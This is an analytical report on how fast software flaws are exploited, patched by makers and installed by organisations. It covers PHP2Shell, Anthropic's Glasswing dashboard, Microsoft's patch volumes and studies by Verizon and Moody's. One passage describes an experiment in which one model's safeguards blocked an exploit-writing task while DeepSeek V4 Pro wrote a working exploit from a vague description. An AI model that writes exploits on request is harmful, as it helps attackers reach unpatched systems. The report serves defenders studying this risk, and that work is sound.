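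The first solid evidence of success came from unpatched honeypots, where Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 working break-ins, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Karimi had deliberately given the honeypots a configuration that favoured the attacker, so the result proved that the attack was possible but not that it worked reliably elsewhere. By then the security firm Trail of Bits also had a private exploit, which its chief executive said worked against standard configurations with ASLR switched on. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr gave "a firm 'No'", for the time being, to the narrower question of whether anyone could reliably break into servers indiscriminately.

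GreyNoise recorded its first successful attack 6 days and 15 hours after the CVE record was published. By that evening its honeypots had received 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses, and two had succeeded, both from the same address. The number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of break-ins, and dividing one by the other wouldn't give a reliable success rate, because many attempts may have been crude copies or aimed at machines that weren't vulnerable. A day later the number of successes had reached six, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026).

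Meanwhile, a more selective attacker had done better. The security company Dream described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group that used PHP2Shell against one vendor's firewalls. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports 25 compromised machines, while Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports 24 firewalls and says the targets were in four countries. Dream told Greig that the attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw because PHP2Shell alone did not give them full control. They had tailored their exploit to that product and its individual versions, which may explain why they succeeded where the mass attacks failed, since firewalls of the same model and version are far more alike than two randomly chosen websites.

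PHP2Shell's time to exploit could be almost anywhere from −4 to 7 days, depending on what counts as exploitation. If a database counts Amazon's sighting, it would list the flaws as zero-days, used four days before the patch. Using Karimi's results instead gives at most 5 days. The reports of real victims date from 28 October, a week after the patch, though Dream's attackers must have started somewhat earlier. The later dates are more useful for most owners of PHP websites, because these owners had several days to patch before anyone was known to have a reliable way in.

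It is hard to tell from outside how many of them used those days. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* follows the patching hour by hour, using the PHP version each internet-facing service reports. It counts a service as patched from the first scan that finds a fixed version, although the upgrade may have happened at any time since the previous scan. Version numbers can also be misleading. sonic0002 (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, notes that a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04 still reports version 8.3.6, while the official fix for that branch is 8.3.36. Ubuntu's supplier repaired the old version without renumbering it, so a count based only on version numbers would wrongly list this server as exposed. PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official patch. Owners of those servers have to move to a newer version or find a repaired copy from someone else, which is likely to take far longer than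 an ordinary update.

### What AI has changed so far

Most of the fall in Mandiant's average came before AI agents could do much hacking. The average fell by 70 days in total, and 58 days of that fall came by 2023. Attackers were also exploiting some flaws very quickly before these agents existed. In 2018, they exploited two flaws within hours of the patch, and Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws from 2018–19 that attackers appeared to be using within two days of an exploit's publication. In 2020, Onapsis detected attacks on a flaw in SAP's business software 72 hours after the patch. Kutscher reports that criminals and spies were using AI to speed up parts of their work in 2025, but Mandiant did not consider it the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

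In 2026, according to xm4ch1ne, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos took only hours to turn a CVE into a working exploit, without human help and under controlled conditions. This shows what the model can do, but it doesn't measure how soon real attackers strike. Times measured on successful attempts should also be reported with a success rate, because a model that exploits one flaw in ten within hours is much less dangerous than one that exploits nine in ten.

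Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found that functional exploits appeared an average of 21 days after the CVE, with a median of 3 days. Most flaws never get a functional exploit, so these figures cover only the flaws that somebody thought worth exploiting. If AI cut the median to a few hours, organisations that patch within a day or two would be significantly worse off. An organisation that takes a month to patch would already have been too late for more than half of Mandiant's 2023 n-days, even without AI.

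In November 2026, Google reported finding a tool that turns patches into exploits. A patch shows what its maker changed, and skilled people have long used this to work out the flaw. Automating that work could let attackers exploit the flaw before even quick organisations can install the patch. It doesn't affect zero-days, which attackers use before there is a patch to study.

Both attackers and defenders had strong AI models and a powerful reason to use them on PHP2Shell. SC Media UK quotes Knott describing an entire industry "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", meaning it was spending heavily on AI to work on the flaws. The Hacker News describes the exploit used against the firewalls as AI-assisted. Even so, the first confirmed break-ins took most of a week, and in 2023 attackers had exploited 29 percent of n-days in that time. The flaws were unusually hard to exploit, and without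 AI the attackers might have needed a month. One case can't settle whether AI sped them up, but it shows that a quick AI-written exploit for one flaw doesn't imply an equally quick one for the next.

Making exploits easier to develop may change the number of flaws that attackers use more than the speed at which they use them. Eighteen of the 41 n-days from 2023 went unexploited for over a month, although a typical functional exploit takes days to appear. In many of those cases attackers were probably busy with something else, or didn't think the target was worth the work. The same is presumably true of many of the 99 percent of flaws with no known exploitation. If AI made those flaws worth attacking, the average time to exploit would be a poor indicator of the change. A wave of attacks on forgotten flaws from 2015 would raise the average by years under Mandiant's rule for 2018–19, and would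 be left out of the figures under its rule for 2023.

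## How long makers take to produce a fix

A maker's work on a flaw usually begins with a private report. Staff reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is, a step called triage. A developer then writes a change, colleagues review it, and testers check that it doesn't break anything else. If other organisations ship the same code, they need time to prepare their own versions. The maker releases the patch only after these steps, and until then an attacker who knows the flaw can use it against almost everyone who runs the software.

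### Where the time goes

In *Talos*, Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017) studied 131 flaws in five open-source programs, including the web server Apache and the database SQLite. Developers patched 43.4 percent of the flaws within 7 days of disclosure, another 23.3 percent within 30 days, and the rest later. The paper's average of 52 days gives each program equal weight. Giving each flaw equal weight raises the average to about 58 days, because Squid, the program with the most flaws, was also the slowest to be patched. These times are measured from disclosure or the public bug report, so they exclude any earlier private work.

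For 21 of the flaws, the researchers could reconstruct the steps from bug reports. They counted the time up to the first attempted patch as triage, from the first attempt to the last as construction, and from the last attempt until the change entered the official code as testing. In the eight cases where creating the patch took more than a day, construction accounted for 89 percent of the time.

Much of the time counted as "construction" was spent on testing and rethinking, not just programming. If a tester found a fault in the first attempt, the days spent finding it and agreeing on a replacement all counted as construction. Nine of the 21 flaws needed between two and six attempts. For one flaw in the file server ProFTPD, the fifth attempt came 96 days after the first, and one of the last comments from testers still reported a bug.

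The size of the fixes also suggests that typing the code is a small part of the work. Przymus and colleagues found that the median fix to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, added four lines of code and removed two. They concluded that the effort goes into identifying and diagnosing the flaw and coordinating the fix across versions. This is an inference, because they measured lines of code rather than working hours, but it fits the bug reports in the older study.

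Coordination is a large job for Linux because its developers maintain several old versions in parallel for users who can't move to the newest one. The average flaw in the study affected almost three of the six long-term versions, and each affected version needed its own adapted and tested fix. The median time from a flaw's introduction to its fix was 1,112 days in the newest of these versions and 2,677 in the oldest. Old versions contain mostly old code, so a flaw found in one today has usually been there for years. The study found almost no connection between a flaw's severity and the time to a fix, but this doesn't show that developers ignore severity, because they didn't know about most of these flaws until near the end of that time. Once they confirm a security flaw, a patch typically takes hours or days, according to the paper.

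A finished patch may still have to wait for a release date. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, so a fix that just misses one release waits four or five weeks for the next. If engineers finish fixes evenly through the month, the schedule delays them by about two weeks on average. The regular schedule helps customers plan, and Microsoft can release an urgent fix early. In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), Microsoft told customers to expect early releases more often.

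### Stopgaps and second patches

Users can sometimes protect themselves before a patch exists by switching off the vulnerable feature. The Stagefright flaw affected almost a billion Android devices. Researchers had found it by April 2015, but no patch was available until August. In the meantime, users could block the worst attacks by turning off the automatic download of media messages. But Huang and colleagues found a setting like this for only 25.2 percent of the flaws they checked.

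The paper's tool, Talos, was meant to fill this gap. It makes a program run its existing error-handling code in place of the vulnerable function. A developer has to know which function contains the flaw but doesn't have to understand exactly what is wrong with it, which avoids most of the slow work described above. The tool stopped the exploits for all 11 real flaws in the test. The paper's estimates imply that it could cover about 54 percent of potential flaws with only a minor loss of function. A maker willing to disable a feature for a few weeks could therefore respond much faster than patch times suggest.

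Some patches also turn out to be incomplete. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) reports that when a Linux flaw called Copy Fail became public in spring 2026, Hyunwoo Kim saw immediately that the fixes were insufficient and shared another patch the same day. Timing studies can miss this problem. Przymus and colleagues, for example, measure the time to the earliest fix in each version of Linux, so they would count a flaw as fixed even if it needed a second patch and attackers could still use it.

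AI can write a candidate patch quickly, but a maintainer still has to check whether it is right. Holt (2026), who works on the free operating system MidnightBSD, argued on a security mailing list that anyone who publishes a flaw without warning should at least use AI to supply a possible fix. May (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that simple patches that look good can hide serious security problems. May's example was a small change made in 2006 to Debian's copy of the encryption software OpenSSL, which then generated keys that were easy to guess.

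### Embargoes and the rumour experiment

Kim's second patch for Linux was supposed to be under embargo. By convention, people who find a flaw keep its details secret for 90 days after discovering it, or until about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The delay gives the maker time to write a fix and users time to install it.

Linux developers often work on a security fix in public and keep only its purpose secret, which works only if nobody else recognises an important fix among all the other changes. Kim posted the code openly and explained the danger only to a closed list of security engineers. Somebody else recognised the fix and said so publicly, which ended the embargo. PHP2Shell's embargo also ended early, when a forum user leaked some of the details the day before the patch came out.

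AI makes it easier to work out a flaw from small clues. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, was fixing a path traversal flaw in an OCaml web library. Such a flaw lets a specially written request fetch files outside the folder a server is supposed to share. Madhavapeddy, quoted in Willison (2026), says developers would usually spend a few days on such a fix and could reasonably take up to two weeks to release it. About ten minutes after the proposed fix appeared online for discussion, his website was receiving requests that tried this kind of attack.

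Madhavapeddy also tested how much an AI agent needed to know to write an exploit. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable blocked the task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, wrote an exploit in under a minute from only a vague description, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that an attacker with the same description could have been using the flaw "well before the public patch was available".

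The experiment with the agent is better evidence than the requests to the website. Automated scanners constantly try path traversal on web servers, so some of those requests might have come anyway, although according to the newsletter they matched the exact pattern of the flaw. The experiment avoids this problem, but it covered only one flaw, of a simple and familiar type, and the person running it already knew the answer. PHP2Shell was much harder, and attackers needed most of a week even with the patch to study. A rumour may therefore be enough for many easy flaws but not for hard ones.

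If a maker warns more organisations during the coordination step, more of them can have a fix ready on release day, but each extra person who knows could start a rumour. A long embargo also gives a rumour more time to spread.

A reader's comment on Schneier's post lists three of Madhavapeddy's proposals: developing fixes in private, shipping them continuously, and "virtual patching". Private development would hide the code that revealed Kim's fix, but it wouldn't stop people from talking, and fewer outsiders could check the fix before release. Continuous shipping removes the wait for a release date, but users have to update more often. Virtual patching means filtering out the attacker's requests before they reach the vulnerable program. Companies that carry traffic for large websites can do this without waiting for anyone to install anything. It works best when malicious requests look different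 from normal ones. Madhavapeddy also asked for volunteer maintainers to get access to the strongest models, which at the time were available mainly to large organisations.

### Project Glasswing

The largest public record of flaws found by AI comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source projects, and the dashboard of Anthropic (2026) tracks what happened to those findings. On 2 November 2026 it showed:

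| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, so faster triage would mostly have added to their backlog. Anthropic nonetheless calls human triage "the rate limiting step", and the security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws.

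That queue has been growing since the spring. By 22 May, according to a dashboard entry quoted on an Openwall mailing list (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, it reported about 21 more flaws a day and learned of just over 3 more patches a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. They will never patch some of these, because the unreviewed reports may include false alarms and maintainers decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing.

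Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May, reports a much more reassuring average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. An average over completed patches leaves out the other 86 percent, so this figure has the same censoring problem.

The November count gives a better idea of the delay. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, more than five months earlier, maintainers would have patched fewer than 40 percent of the flaws reported by that date. Those reports include minor flaws and some false alarms, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without an announcement. Still, the typical delay was probably several months.

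Early on, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in its own update: the 90-day period had barely begun, some patches were missing from the count, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to flaws reported before August, because their 90 days had passed by 2 November.

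Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the figures on behalf of the security company VulnCheck around the start of September. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 as fixed. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. If maintainers can't trust a report's severity rating, they have to do more of the triage themselves. In 18 cases somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so the delay in reporting also created unnecessary work.

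The confirmed share is also hard to interpret. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates of known flaws and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, five findings from Mythos yielded one vulnerability. Five findings are too few to contradict the overall rate, but they show how much maintainers and reviewers can differ on what makes a report useful. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company later found many duplicates among its own reports and stopped counting them, which made three of the November totals lower than October's.

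### Where maintainers' time has become the limit

Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. The maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, wrote in an online comment quoted by Willison that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month, roughly 240 times the earlier monthly rate. About three quarters of the reports contained something worth looking at, so the maintainer couldn't safely ignore them. Handling them took a huge amount of time, even with AI helping to sort them and draft fixes.

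Holt needs a few hours to make a release, on top of the time for patching and testing, and a hobbyist with a day job can't start right away if a flaw becomes public during working hours. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. The maintainer of rclone used to get a CVE number from the code-hosting site GitHub in two or three days, but by August it took three or four weeks. The project now releases its fixes without waiting for the numbers.

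Organisations with paid staff and control over their own code have patched much faster. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, compared with 3 a day for flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos. These numbers come from a company that sells the models, and they don't show how hard the flaws were to fix or how many patches needed a second attempt. But Anthropic's explanation for the difference is plausible. A business fixing its own code doesn't have to wait for a volunteer to get to an outsider's report.

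### Microsoft's record releases

Microsoft, which has a large staff, has sped up both finding and fixing flaws. A year ago it was patching around 100 a month. In September 2026 it patched 974, according to CyberScoop, and in October it patched 1,413, more than in the whole of 2020, the previous record year. It patched 1,094 in November (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*), and its total for the year so far is more than 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Other makers are also issuing large batches. Google's Chrome release of 3 November fixed 213 flaws, and a new version of Firefox a week later fixed almost 100.

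Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes how the company uses AI at almost every step of finding and fixing flaws. Several models examine the code and debate whether each suspected flaw is real, and a separate system tries to prove those that remain before an engineer sees them. AI tools then suggest fixes and choose which tests to run, but people still review the code. Windows updates also go through compatibility testing before release.

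Microsoft can now produce about ten times as many fixes a month, but its release counts don't measure how long each one took. If the company finds flaws faster than it fixes them, the average flaw could be waiting longer than before. A count of flaws awaiting a fix, like the one on Anthropic's dashboard, would show whether this is happening.

The extra fixes make more work for companies that use the software, which often test updates before installing them. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports warnings that the volume is straining their security teams. Microsoft has started sorting flaws into "risk cohorts" to help customers analyse large batches. The Zero Day Initiative, in *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), welcomed this as a return to Microsoft's old practice of covering several flaws in one bulletin.

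Attackers were already using very few of these flaws when the patches came out. The October and November releases each fixed only one that was under attack. Between January and mid-October 2026, Microsoft patched more than 4,000 flaws, while CISA added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its KEV catalogue. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports flaws, doesn't take the low number of zero-days to mean that attackers are less active. Childs says AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding and exploiting flaws in software whose source code is secret. If that is right, attackers could use AI to study each release of a thousand patches while customers are still testing them.

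## How long organisations take to install a fix

When a vendor releases a patch, every organisation that runs the software has to find its affected machines, test the patch and install it. An attacker with a fixed set of exploits loses the use of them as fast as organisations complete this work.

### Verizon's 43 days

The US telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, based on records from almost a hundred contributors. The latest edition, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Its patching figures cover flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue and come from more than 13,000 organisations.

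In the table below, the median times and the shares fully fixed are from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026). The number of flaws per organisation is from CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The other shares are from CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) and Zafran's *Patches take weeks exploits take hours*, except the 50 percent, which is 100 percent minus the other two shares for that year.

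| KEV flaws | Year before | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Partly fixed | 50% | 58% |
| Not fixed at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median number per organisation | 11 | 16 |

A single machine either has a patch or lacks it, so "partly fixed" presumably means that an organisation patched only some of its affected machines. An intruder who needs only one way in can still use a partly fixed flaw, and by that standard 74 percent of the flaws stayed open. CPO Magazine treats the 58 percent that were partly fixed as a mitigating factor because someone was at least working on them, which is fair as a comment on effort.

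Verizon's median of 43 days most likely covers only the 26 percent of flaws that organisations finished fixing, which makes it another case of the censoring problem. CyberScoop quotes the full report's description of the median as the time "for a vulnerability to be fully patched by detection", so Verizon seems to count from when a scanner first detects the flaw to when the organisation has fixed its last affected machine. If Verizon had included the unfinished cases, the median would almost certainly be much longer than 43 days, and perhaps longer than the whole year of observation.

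Verizon's 2025 edition gave 32 days as the median only for flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, and reported that organisations had fully fixed 54 percent of those flaws. If the new edition took its 32-day figure from there, part of the 11-day increase comes from comparing edge devices with all kinds of products.

The share fully fixed may have fallen because organisations had more flaws to fix but finished about the same number. The median organisation had 11 of these flaws in the first year and 16 in the second. Thirty-eight percent of 11 and 26 percent of 16 are both about 4.2. Multiplying a median by an overall share gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a typical organisation finished fixing about four flaws each year. It also started on more of them in the second year, about 13 compared with 10.

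Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, similarly said in a presentation quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers* that "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore," because the volume of patches makes it impossible. But in the records that Qualys contributed, completed repairs, counted machine by machine, rose from 285 million to 480 million, partly because the company was scanning more machines. Organisations were installing far more patches but fully fixing about as many flaws as before.

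### Moody's 87 days

*Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026), published in April by the credit-rating agency, gives a median of 87 days to patch exploited flaws, 107 days for others and 59 days for flaws linked to ransomware. It uses data from February and explains the method. Moody's reported the 87-day and 107-day figures again in October 2026, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

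Verizon's median is half as long, and Qualys's median, 9 days from detection to repair, is about a tenth as long. All three figures concern exploited flaws, but they measure different things.

| | Verizon | Qualys | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | More than 13,000 | More than 10,000 | About 9,500 that issue rated debt |
| Source of data | Contributors' scanning records | Its customers' scanning records | Bitsight's scans from the internet |
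| Clock starts | Flaw detected | Flaw detected on one machine | Flaw first seen from outside |
| Clock stops | All affected machines fixed | That machine fixed | Flaw not seen for 15 days |
| Unfinished cases | Apparently left out | Left out | Included |
| Median | 43 days | 9 days | 87 days |

The difference between Verizon and Qualys is mostly a difference between the last machine and the typical one. Qualys found that organisations had closed 91 percent of individual cases by the end of observation, which seems impossible to square with Verizon's 26 percent. But suppose a flaw affects 14 machines in an organisation, and its staff have a 91 percent chance of fixing each one. They will fix all 14 only

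0.91¹⁴ = 27 percent

of the time. Machines in the same organisation are not independent in this way, and some flaws affect one machine while others affect thousands. Still, the example shows that staff can fix the great majority of machines and leave most flaws open somewhere.

Some differences between Moody's method and the others should make its figure shorter. Bitsight, the security-rating company whose scans Moody's uses, needs days or weeks to learn to recognise a new flaw from outside, so it starts counting late. Poireault's article therefore makes patching look faster than it was by counting the three months from disclosure. Outside scans also over-represent the internet-facing systems that administrators tend to patch first.

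The kind of machine probably matters more. A scan from the internet can detect servers, firewalls and network equipment, but not the laptops behind them. In Qualys' data on 52 well-documented flaws, the median repair took less than 14 days on laptops and other endpoints. It took 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic application server, 231 for one in F5's network equipment and 232 for one in Cisco's IOS XE. Laptops far outnumber routers, so they dominate any total that counts every machine.

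The same effect may explain a disagreement between two of Verizon's own contributors. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) groups KEV flaws by type of product and finds that more than half of the affected machines were still unfixed in nearly every group, with software-development tools the worst, while Qualys reports only 9 percent of cases still open. Averaging by product group gives a rarely patched development tool as much weight as Windows.

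Moody's analysis also includes flaws that were still visible when observation ended. Including these flaws has a larger effect on the median when more of them remain open. The effect is small for Qualys. The median completed repair took 13 days from the KEV listing, while the survival curve, which includes the open cases, reaches 50 percent between two and three weeks.

The measured time also depends on which organisations are studied. In 2024, Bitsight scanned more than a million organisations of all sizes and found a median of 174 days to fix KEV flaws, twice what Moody's found among companies, banks and governments large enough to borrow on the bond market. The Moody's figure covers only the roughly 35 percent of KEV flaws that Bitsight can detect from outside.

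Which of these medians applies depends on the attacker. A worm that spreads from laptop to laptop has to work within about 9 days, the Qualys median. An intruder targeting one particular large company through its network equipment may have months.

Another common statistic, the age of the flaws that are still open, makes things look worse than any of these. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that Detectify, a scanning company, found that between 86 and 97 percent of the open critical and high-severity flaws at 1,293 firms were at least 90 days old. This doesn't mean that firms take more than 90 days to fix most flaws. If a firm finds 100 flaws a week, fixes 90 of them within days and never fixes the other 10, then after three years it will have a backlog of 1,560 flaws, more than nine tenths of them over 90 days old.

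The backlog of unpatched flaws may nonetheless matter more for security than typical patching speed. Moody's found no clear relationship between how fast an industry patched and how many of its members had suffered a breach. But industries in which more organisations had an exploited flaw open for at least 45 days suffered more breaches over the following two years. Software companies had many such flaws even though they were among the fastest to patch. Size could explain part of the link between these flaws and breaches. In an average month, 78 percent of the organisations with the largest internet presence had an exploited flaw open that long, compared with 7 percent of those with the smallest, and a large presence also gives attackers other ways in.

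### Older measurements

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) examined patching on 8.4 million computers over five years, using data from the antivirus company Symantec. It covered 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, including browsers and document readers. For the median flaw, half of the vulnerable computers had the patch after 45 days. When an exploit was released, the median share of vulnerable computers already patched was at most 14 percent. An attacker who waited for someone else to publish an exploit could therefore still use it on about six in seven of those computers.

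In 2019, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied organisations instead of individual computers. The organisations had closed half of their flaws after 100 days and three quarters after 392. At a steady rate, closing half of the remainder would have taken another 100 days, but it took 292. Kenna and Cyentia also found that a typical organisation, whatever its size, could fix only about one in ten of its open flaws in a month. This earlier finding is consistent with Verizon's impression of a fixed limit.

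The figures of 45, 100 and 43 days can't be read as a trend. Nappa and colleagues counted home computers running programs that often update themselves, while Kenna counted all kinds of flaws on company networks, most of which nobody was exploiting. The four years of Qualys data allow a more consistent comparison. In the latest year, 35 percent of cases were still open 28 days after the KEV listing, which was no better than two years earlier, although the figure had dropped to 27 percent in between.

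### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the part nobody fixes

Organisations patch famous flaws much faster, at least at first. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable when the flaw became public. Two days later, when the study's regular scans began, the share among the million most visited sites was down to 11 percent. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3 percent were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure.

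The security researcher Robert Graham scanned the whole internet for the same flaw and saw an even sharper change of pace.

| Graham's scans in 2014 | Vulnerable systems |
|---|---|
| April, just after disclosure | About 600,000 |
| May | 318,239 |
| June | 309,197 |

Almost half of the vulnerable systems disappeared in the first month, and about 3 percent of the remainder in the second. Graham concluded that people had stopped trying to install the fix. In January 2017, Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, still found almost 200,000 vulnerable services.

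Tenable found Log4Shell, the flaw in the logging tool Log4j, on about one in ten of the machines it tested in December 2021 and on 2.5 percent by October 2022. By then, only 28 percent of organisations had removed it completely. As in the Qualys and Verizon results, most affected machines had been fixed but most organisations were still exposed. Tenable also found that the flaw had come back on 29 percent of machines after a complete fix, which a survival curve will miss if it treats every repair as permanent. The flaw can return when, for instance, somebody installs another program that contains the old version.

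Qualys reconstructed how quickly organisations fixed Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool. The average organisation had about 400 affected machines. About 230 were still vulnerable after two weeks, about 90 after 55 days, and 15 after a year. Microsoft did not release its patch until roughly two weeks after disclosure, so many of the early fixes must have been workarounds, such as switching the tool off.

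Qualys multiplies the number of vulnerable machines by the number of days each stays vulnerable, and calls the result "Risk Mass". For Follina, this came to about 33,000 machine-days, 12,000 of them before anyone disclosed the flaw. Of the 20,800 after disclosure, 70 percent came after day 23, when the busiest period of patching was over. Speeding up the first three weeks of patching would therefore remove less exposure than patching the remaining machines sooner. Spies used Follina before disclosure, and ransomware gangs were using it by the time only these late machines were unpatched.

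This slow tail weakens the argument that defenders will make a frozen attacker's methods useless. A ten-year-old exploit may still work for an attacker that will accept any organisation as a target. If the attacker needs to break into a particular organisation, its success depends on whether that organisation is slow to install fixes.

### Why patching takes so long

The main difficulty in fixing Log4Shell was finding where the flaw was. Programmers build the affected component, Log4j, into other products, often inside yet another component, so an organisation could be running it in hundreds of places without having installed it directly. A US government review board found that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding, roughly sixteen years of work for one person. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told CPO Magazine that speed "was never the bottleneck"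 with Log4Shell, since teams could not patch what they had not found. Some teams gained time by blocking outgoing connections that the attack needed.

Then somebody has to test the patch and find a time to install it. A laptop may need only a restart, but updating the router that connects a hospital to its laboratory means cutting the connection, so staff wait for an agreed maintenance period, which might come once a month. They also need a way to undo the update if it goes wrong. Moody's, citing NIST, says this takes longer still in factories and other industrial plants because updates there need extensive testing and can interrupt a physical process. Older equipment may have no update at all, in which case the owner has to replace the machine, disconnect it, or put some other protection in front of it.

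Many of the machines that take longest to fix are ones that nobody feels responsible for. Qualys lists forgotten servers, remote laptops and systems that departments set up without telling the IT staff. The median time to fix Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a framework for Java programs, was 49 days, but these machines helped push the average up to 266. In the latest year of Qualys's data, the share of KEV cases still open fell only from 9.7 percent on day 280 to 9.0 percent on day 364, which suggests that organisations had practically stopped working on them by then.

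Some of the delay is not technical. Verizon also looked at how outside suppliers secured their cloud accounts. It took a month to resolve half of the cases where accounts lacked a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, and almost eight months to resolve half of the cases involving weak passwords and badly set permissions. Correcting a permission doesn't require waiting for a software maker, and rarely means stopping a production line. Low priority, or confusion over whose job it is, seems a better explanation.

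The growing number of patches, including Microsoft's record releases, makes each of these problems worse because the same people have to test more updates in the same maintenance period. Verizon's figures end in October 2025, before the largest of those releases. Moody's data end in February 2026, and Moody's says remediation times may have changed since.

### Automatic updates

Software is patched fastest when updates require nothing from the user. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, compared four browsers by checking which versions visitors to Google's websites were using. Three weeks after a release, 97 percent of active Chrome users had the new version, which Chrome installed in the background without asking. The figure was 85 percent for Firefox, which asked users first, and 53 percent for Apple's Safari. It was 24 percent for Opera, which made users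 go through nearly the same steps as a first installation.

Nappa and colleagues found that patches reached half of a program's users significantly sooner when the program updated automatically. By contrast, WinRAR users had to download each new version themselves, and about 15 percent of systems still had the program's 2023 flaw a year after disclosure, according to Qualys.

When software runs in the cloud, the maker fixes it on its own servers, which protects all its customers at once. Deployment takes only as long as the maker needs to update its machines, which may be hours. But customers can't test the change first, and they depend entirely on the maker to notice the problem.

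One measurement of how quickly a change can spread came from an accident. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows machines running Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of attack. The rules were meant to recognise a technique that attackers had recently begun using to control hijacked computers, so they were the kind of countermeasure that would threaten a frozen attacker.

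The rules contained an error. Falcon's code expected 21 inputs but received 20, and Windows crashed when the code tried to read the missing one. Because Falcon starts together with Windows, many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, or about 1,800 for every second the file was available. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

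Undoing the damage took far longer, because a computer that can't start can't receive a fix. Staff had to go to many of the computers, start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's customers needed almost a week to get 97 percent of their Falcon installations on Windows running again. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies at 5.4 billion dollars.

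CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the program, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once because they were supposed to be urgent and harmless. It has since introduced staged releases for the rules too, which add little delay. If the company had first sent the file to one percent of those 8.5 million machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the other 99 percent would have received working rules a few hours later.

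The accident shows that a defender with the right access can change millions of machines in about an hour. This applies to detection rules and other small changes that one company controls. Cisco's routers couldn't have been fixed this way because their owners decide when to update them. After July 2024, some of those owners probably had another reason to test updates before installing them.

### What a binding deadline changed

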